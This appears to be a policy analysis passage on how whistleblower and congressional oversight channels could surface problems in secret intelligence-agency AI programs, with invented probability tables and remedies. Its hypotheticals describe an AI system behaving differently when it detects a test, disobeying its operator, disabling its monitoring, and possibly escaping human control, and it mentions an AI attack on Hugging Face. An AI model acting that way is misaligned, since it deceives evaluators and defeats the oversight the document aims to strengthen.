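Section 6601 directs the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign governments. Section 6602 requires the head of each intelligence agency to track how well its AI systems perform, including their safety and lawfulness. Section 6603 calls for testing standards proportionate to risk, and for secure computing facilities where agencies can test models before buying them. It also extends the intelligence community's AI policies, as far as possible, to publicly available models that agencies run on classified systems.

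The testing standards could give a whistleblower a written rule to cite if a company broke it. But none of the three sections requires an agency to send Congress its test results.

It is also unclear who is working on the testing standards. Section 6603 assigns them to the intelligence community's chief AI officer or another official chosen by the DNI. Avril Haines, the DNI under President Biden, appointed a chief AI officer, but Federal News Network reported in July 2026 that no statute created the post and that it was unclear whether anyone held it. The House's intelligence bill would establish the post by law.

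Section 705 of S. 4615 would go further by requiring reports to Congress in advance. Within 90 days of enactment, and every 180 days after that, the DNI would have to tell the intelligence committees about any "novel use" of AI that an intelligence agency was considering for the following year. A use would be novel if it met any of these tests:

- The capability was not in the agency's existing inventory of AI uses.
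- The use would break a restriction in that inventory.
- Executive branch policy classed the use as high-impact.

Each report would describe the planned use, its risks, any measures to reduce them, the tests already done and the tests still needed. The reports would be classified, and the requirement would expire on October 1, 2032.

The engineer would have a second ground for complaint, a false statement to Congress, if the DNI repeated her company's false figure in such a report. The committees would also know that the system existed and have a test result to ask about.

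Under this timetable, an agency could argue that it never had to report some novel uses. Suppose the DNI sends a report on April 1, an agency thinks of a new use on April 10, and the agency deploys the system in August. By the next deadline, in late September, the agency is no longer "considering" the use, and the system may already be in its inventory. The senators presumably did not intend this, since the committee's summary says that reports should come before deployment. They could fix it by also requiring notice of any novel use begun since the previous report.

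*Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from the Office of Senator Mark Kelly, describes the bill's AI measures as bringing transparency and accountability to the agencies. Some of these measures would mainly help the agencies themselves. Section 703 would create a process to track security incidents involving AI systems. It would also require the DNI to consider rules for AI agents (systems that can act on their own), including rules on logging their actions and detecting unexpected behavior. An inspector general could check a complaint against those logs, but the section does not require agencies to send them to Congress.

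Section 705 would also apply only to intelligence agencies. The Army could put a new model into a special access program, or a nuclear laboratory could start using one for weapons design, and the DNI's report would not have to include either use.

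## How reliably the channels would surface an AI problem

Even where the law covers an AI program, a problem in it has to get through all five steps, from a witness noticing it to an official acting on it. Some kinds of problem would get much further than others.

### Four problems

Suppose an intelligence agency is developing an AI system in a secret program, and four things go wrong. A contractor bills the agency for computing time it never supplied. Analysts use the system to search Americans' messages illegally. Managers hide a safety test that the system failed. The system shows signs of pursuing goals its developers did not intend, for example by following instructions only when it seems to recognize a test.

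| Step | Misspent money | Illegal surveillance | Suppressed safety test | Unintended goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Staff who see the bills and the usage records | Analysts who run or read the searches | Anyone who sees both the test result and the report | A few testers, if the system misbehaves while they are watching |
| Report | Waste or fraud | A breach of law | A serious deficiency, perhaps a false statement to Congress | No obvious category |
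| Pass on | Likely | Likely, unless government lawyers approved the searches | Likely, if the documents conflict | Doubtful, because it may look like a technical disagreement |
| Check | An accountant compares the records | A lawyer compares the searches with the rules | An investigator needs the original logs | Specialists need the system itself, and may disagree |
| Act | The agency recovers the money | The agency head stops the searches | The agency head stops using the system | Nobody may know how to fix it |

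Fraud and illegal surveillance fit legal categories that inspectors general have used for decades. Their investigators also see ordinary misconduct most often. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community fully upheld the allegations in two of the 11 investigations it completed between October 2025 and March 2026. One involved faked project-management certificates, and the other involved an employee who promoted a private business on a Top Secret computer system.

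A complaint in a familiar category can still fail. The ICIG rejected the complaint about an order to collect intelligence on Americans partly because the alleged order might have been only a discussion. An AI system could make such a case easier to prove if it keeps logs, because a typed instruction to search for an American's name would leave a record, unlike a remark to a subordinate.

The engineer's case, which concerns a suppressed test, can succeed because the documents conflict. An investigator can see that the logs record 40 acts of disobedience and the report lists 4, even if nobody agrees on what the 40 mean.

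The system with unintended goals may not have broken any law or wasted any money. The tester's supervisor could say that the test was badly designed, or that more training will remove the behavior, and the supervisor might be right. An inspector general could then treat the complaint as a dispute between technicians. If the tester wants the agency to stop using the system, the complaint could also look like a difference of opinion about public policy, which the statute excludes.

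The ICIG objected that the complainant in the abuse-of-authority case was mostly speculating about motives, which is a bad sign for the tester. A complaint about what an AI system is trying to do is also a claim about motive, and it is harder to check by interviewing colleagues. The tester would do better to look for a plainer fact, such as a required test that managers skipped or a finding they left out of a report.

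### Whether a disputed risk is a "substantial and specific danger"

The laws against retaliation cover reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and the ICIG may investigate such reports. A complaint that met this standard would not go to Congress on that basis alone.

The main civil service law uses the same phrase. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A danger that could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions did not qualify. The case did not involve intelligence staff, but an inspector general could well look to it for guidance.

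A warning that future versions of a system might escape human control would probably fail that test. The harm could be enormous, but experts dispute how likely it is and when it would happen. A report that the system disobeyed its operator in 40 of 200 trials, and that the Army will let it steer armed drones over a town in May, should pass, even if experts disagree about why it disobeyed.

The phrase can therefore cover a disputed risk if someone has observed a failure and the dispute is about its cause or size, but probably not if the dispute is about whether any failure will occur. The complainant needs only a reasonable belief, and it is hard to call a belief unreasonable if several qualified people share it. But an inspector general who consults one expert, chosen by the agency, may never hear from those people.

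### What is different about AI

In an AI program, the few people with access also need the training to understand the evidence. An analyst who could read the A-12's cost reports could find the overrun with simple arithmetic. Checking an AI system might take weeks and require the exact version tested and enough computing power to run it again.

Specialists can also struggle to judge AI risks from a written report alone. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed a February 2026 report in which the AI company Anthropic assessed the risks of its own models. One of Anthropic's conclusions was that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research was very low. METR (2026) would probably have rejected that conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests. An inspector general working to the 14-day limit may have only what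 the agency provides.

AI systems are also taking over work that people used to do. In a letter to a British parliamentary committee, White (2026), the head of Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, summarized a later METR study. The study found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with substantial uncertainty. If AI agents run the trials, read the logs and draft the report, the engineer may never open the file that would have alarmed her. An agency could tell the agents to flag discrepancies, but the flags would go to whoever runs the agents.

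There is little public evidence about inspectors general's own AI expertise. The ICIG's 2026 report gives staffing details only in a classified version. The public descriptions of the 12 audits, inspections and reviews then under way don't mention AI, although one of the projects concerns an unnamed sensitive program. The office does have some experience with AI. It says its earlier work on how the DNI's office was adopting AI led to several provisions in the fiscal 2026 intelligence law. It also hires outside accountants and information security assessors, so it could presumably hire people to test AI models.

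Getting the evidence may be harder than hiring the experts. The ICIG's office has a legal right to agencies' records but no technical means of reaching most of those held outside the DNI's office. It often has to ask agency staff for them, and those staff may be close to the people under investigation or work for them. The office warns that this creates "opportunities for concealment or obstruction" and can delay its work on urgent concerns. An agency could hand over an edited set of test logs, and an investigator without AI training might not notice.

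### A calculation with invented numbers

All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose each person who notices a problem reports it with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* witnesses reports it is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Suppose also that a report gets passed on with probability 0.7, and that the recipient can verify it with probability 0.5.

| | 20 witnesses | 5 witnesses |
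|---|---|---|
| At least one report | 88% | 41% |
| A report gets passed on | 61% | 29% |
| The recipient verifies it | 31% | 14% |

The smaller program is less than half as likely to produce a verified report. Even these figures hold only if people have noticed the problem, and they don't cover whether anyone acts on it.

Witnesses are unlikely to decide independently, because they have the same managers and hear the same stories about what happened to the last person who complained. Shared fear removes much of the benefit of having more witnesses. Suppose that in half of all programs each witness reports with probability 0.2, and that in the other half everyone is too afraid to report. The average is still 0.1, but the chance of at least one report from 20 witnesses falls from 88 percent to 49 percent. With five witnesses, it falls only from 41 percent to 34 percent.

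More witnesses also cannot overcome the limit set by a single gatekeeper. If every report goes to the same inspector general, who passes on 70 percent of problems, and the recipient can verify half of those, at most 35 percent of problems will be verified, however many people report them. An inspector general who dismissed the first report would probably dismiss the second for the same reason. A second route helps only if a different person makes the decision.

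### Delay and the pace of AI

METR measures AI progress by a model's "time horizon", the number of hours skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software work, are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow about tenfold in a year.

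| Delay | Length | Time horizon at the end, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on security direction in the Senate's bill | 7 days | 1.05 times |
| The 2019 complaint, from filing to Congress | 44 days | 1.3 times |
| The 2025 complaint, from the request for security direction | About 8 months | 4.7 times |
| The CIA inspector general's review of the detention program | About 16 months | 22 times |

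The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. A change of that size would put the eight-month increase between about 4.1-fold and 5.5-fold.

It is less clear what the increase means. Fithian (2026) says in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Performance on tests may also exaggerate performance at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares estimates based on METR's tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long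 as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the test-based trend predicted.

But even slower progress could make an eight-month-old complaint out of date. The agency might have replaced the system by then and could say that the replacement had fixed the problem. An investigator would need the old version to check. An inspector general who receives a complaint about an AI system should therefore immediately ask the agency to preserve that version, its logs and its test setup. This would take little effort and could be done before anyone decided whether the complaint was credible.

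### The optimistic case

Some people at AI companies have objected publicly. *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that in October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired accused the company of dismissing them for warning about the dangers of AI, which OpenAI denied. If AI staff are more outspoken than the example assumes, problems in small programs are much more likely to be reported. If five witnesses each had a 0.3 probability of reporting instead of 0.1, at least one would report 83 percent of the time.

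The firings may also make others less willing to speak. In an open letter quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the three researchers wrote that communications about their dismissal had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". OpenAI accused them of a "significant breach of trust", alleging that they shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. They deny mishandling confidential information.

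The complaints of 2019 and 2025 also give some reason for optimism, because they eventually reached members of Congress. But these are cases the public knows about, and a complaint that an official successfully buried would not be among them.

The best reason for optimism is deterrence. A manager who wants to hide a failed test cannot know whether a colleague will report it or an auditor will ask for the logs. Even a 14 percent chance of exposure might deter someone whose career would end if the failure came out. It doesn't deter everyone. The A-12's managers understated its costs even though auditors were likely to examine the contract eventually.

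Deterrence works only against deliberate wrongdoing, though. Fear of an audit would not help anyone notice that a system had unintended goals. It could even discourage managers from testing for them, because nobody could accuse them of hiding results if they ran no tests.

### Remedies by the step they repair

Congress could improve the odds in several ways. The table applies four remedies to the program with five witnesses, using more invented numbers.

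| Remedy | Step it mainly repairs | Assumed effect | Chance of a verified report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 14% |
| AI disclosure law | Passing on | Probability rises from 0.7 to 0.9 | 18% |
| GAO access | Checking | A second, independent checker, who succeeds half the time | 21% |
| Guaranteed read-in for inspectors general | Checking | Probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | 23% |
| A technical auditor inside the program | Noticing and reporting | One more witness, who reports with probability 0.8 | 31% |
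| All four | | | 71% |

The ranking depends on the invented numbers, but each remedy would help more if Congress also adopted the others. For example, a new witness is of limited use if the inspector general can't check the witness's report.

**Technical auditors inside programs.** In the example, one auditor who notices the problem has the same effect as 15 ordinary witnesses. Two AI companies began trying something similar in late 2026. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Six METR employees now work in the company's offices and use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

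A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people there for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce is running a six-week pilot, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

The argument for embedding evaluators is that serious problems can arise during training or internal use, before outsiders have a finished model to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says tests of a final version could not have caught it. The same would be true of problems in a secret program that used a model for months before outsiders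 examined it.

These arrangements have limits that a government version should avoid. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. When the British committee asked about the redactions, White said that Anthropic could not provide the missing information, and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. The US lawmakers who read the 2025 complaint without the intelligence report behind it had a similar difficulty.

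OpenAI's terms would cause more trouble in a secret program. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who approach its team without the company's advance approval. OpenAI says the assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) points out that Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Under such rules, an engineer who approached the auditor would reveal herself to her managers.

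In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small, and that Anthropic can revoke its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Congress could address the objection about revocable access by employing the auditors through an inspector general or GAO, and by requiring notice to the relevant committees whenever an agency removed an auditor.

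The security risk is high because an auditor would see almost everything. A foreign spy who recruited one could learn about the whole program, and an auditor who covered several programs could combine the secrets of each. Giving each auditor only one program would limit the damage but require more specialists.

**A dedicated AI disclosure law.** Such a law could be modeled on the one for reporting secret UAP programs, which has a 72-hour deadline. It could cover every agency, as well as the subcontractors' staff whom the urgent-concern procedure may leave out. It could also define what to report by what a witness saw, such as a system disobeying its operator, disabling its monitoring or behaving differently when it detected a test. The witness would not have to show that experts agreed about the danger. This is the only one of the four remedies that would make unintended goals a separate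 legal category.

The office that received these reports would hold a list of secret AI programs and their weaknesses, which foreign spies would badly want. A low threshold for reporting would also produce mistaken reports, and checking each one would mean telling more people about a program. Congress could reduce both risks by limiting the first report to a code for the program and the type of event, and keeping the evidence in the program's own secure rooms.

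**Guaranteed read-in for inspectors general.** Congress could require every new secret program to admit a named person from the responsible inspector general's office before work began, so the office would not need an insider's nomination later. This would add only one or two people to each access list, so it would probably pose the least security risk of the four remedies. But it would do little for an AI program unless at least one of those people could read test logs or bring in someone who could.

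The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence has endorsed fast clearances or one-time read-ins for leading AI vendors and researchers, to help counter foreign threats. An inspector general could do the same for a specialist needed on a single complaint. The specialist should have no financial stake in the company under review, a condition Anthropic also sets for its evaluators.

The direct electronic access to agencies' records that the ICIG requested carries a greater risk, because a hacker who broke into that one office might reach the secrets of many agencies. Investigators could instead read the records inside each program's facility, which would be slower but safer.

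**GAO access.** GAO could give Congress a second opinion from people who do not work for the president. The Senate committee's report on this year's intelligence bill directs GAO to audit an intelligence unit that helps vet Chinese nationals' applications for student and research visas, and to brief the committee within 180 days. The committee could order a similar audit of how agencies test AI systems. The agencies could still withhold records under Directive 114 unless Congress overrode the directive.

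Secrets could reach more committees, a security risk that Congress could limit by restricting each report to the committees that already oversee the program. Speed is a harder problem to solve. Even if GAO met a 180-day deadline, AI time horizons would roughly triple in that time at METR's estimated rate. GAO would therefore be better suited to examining how an agency tests all its systems than to deciding whether one of them is safe to use.
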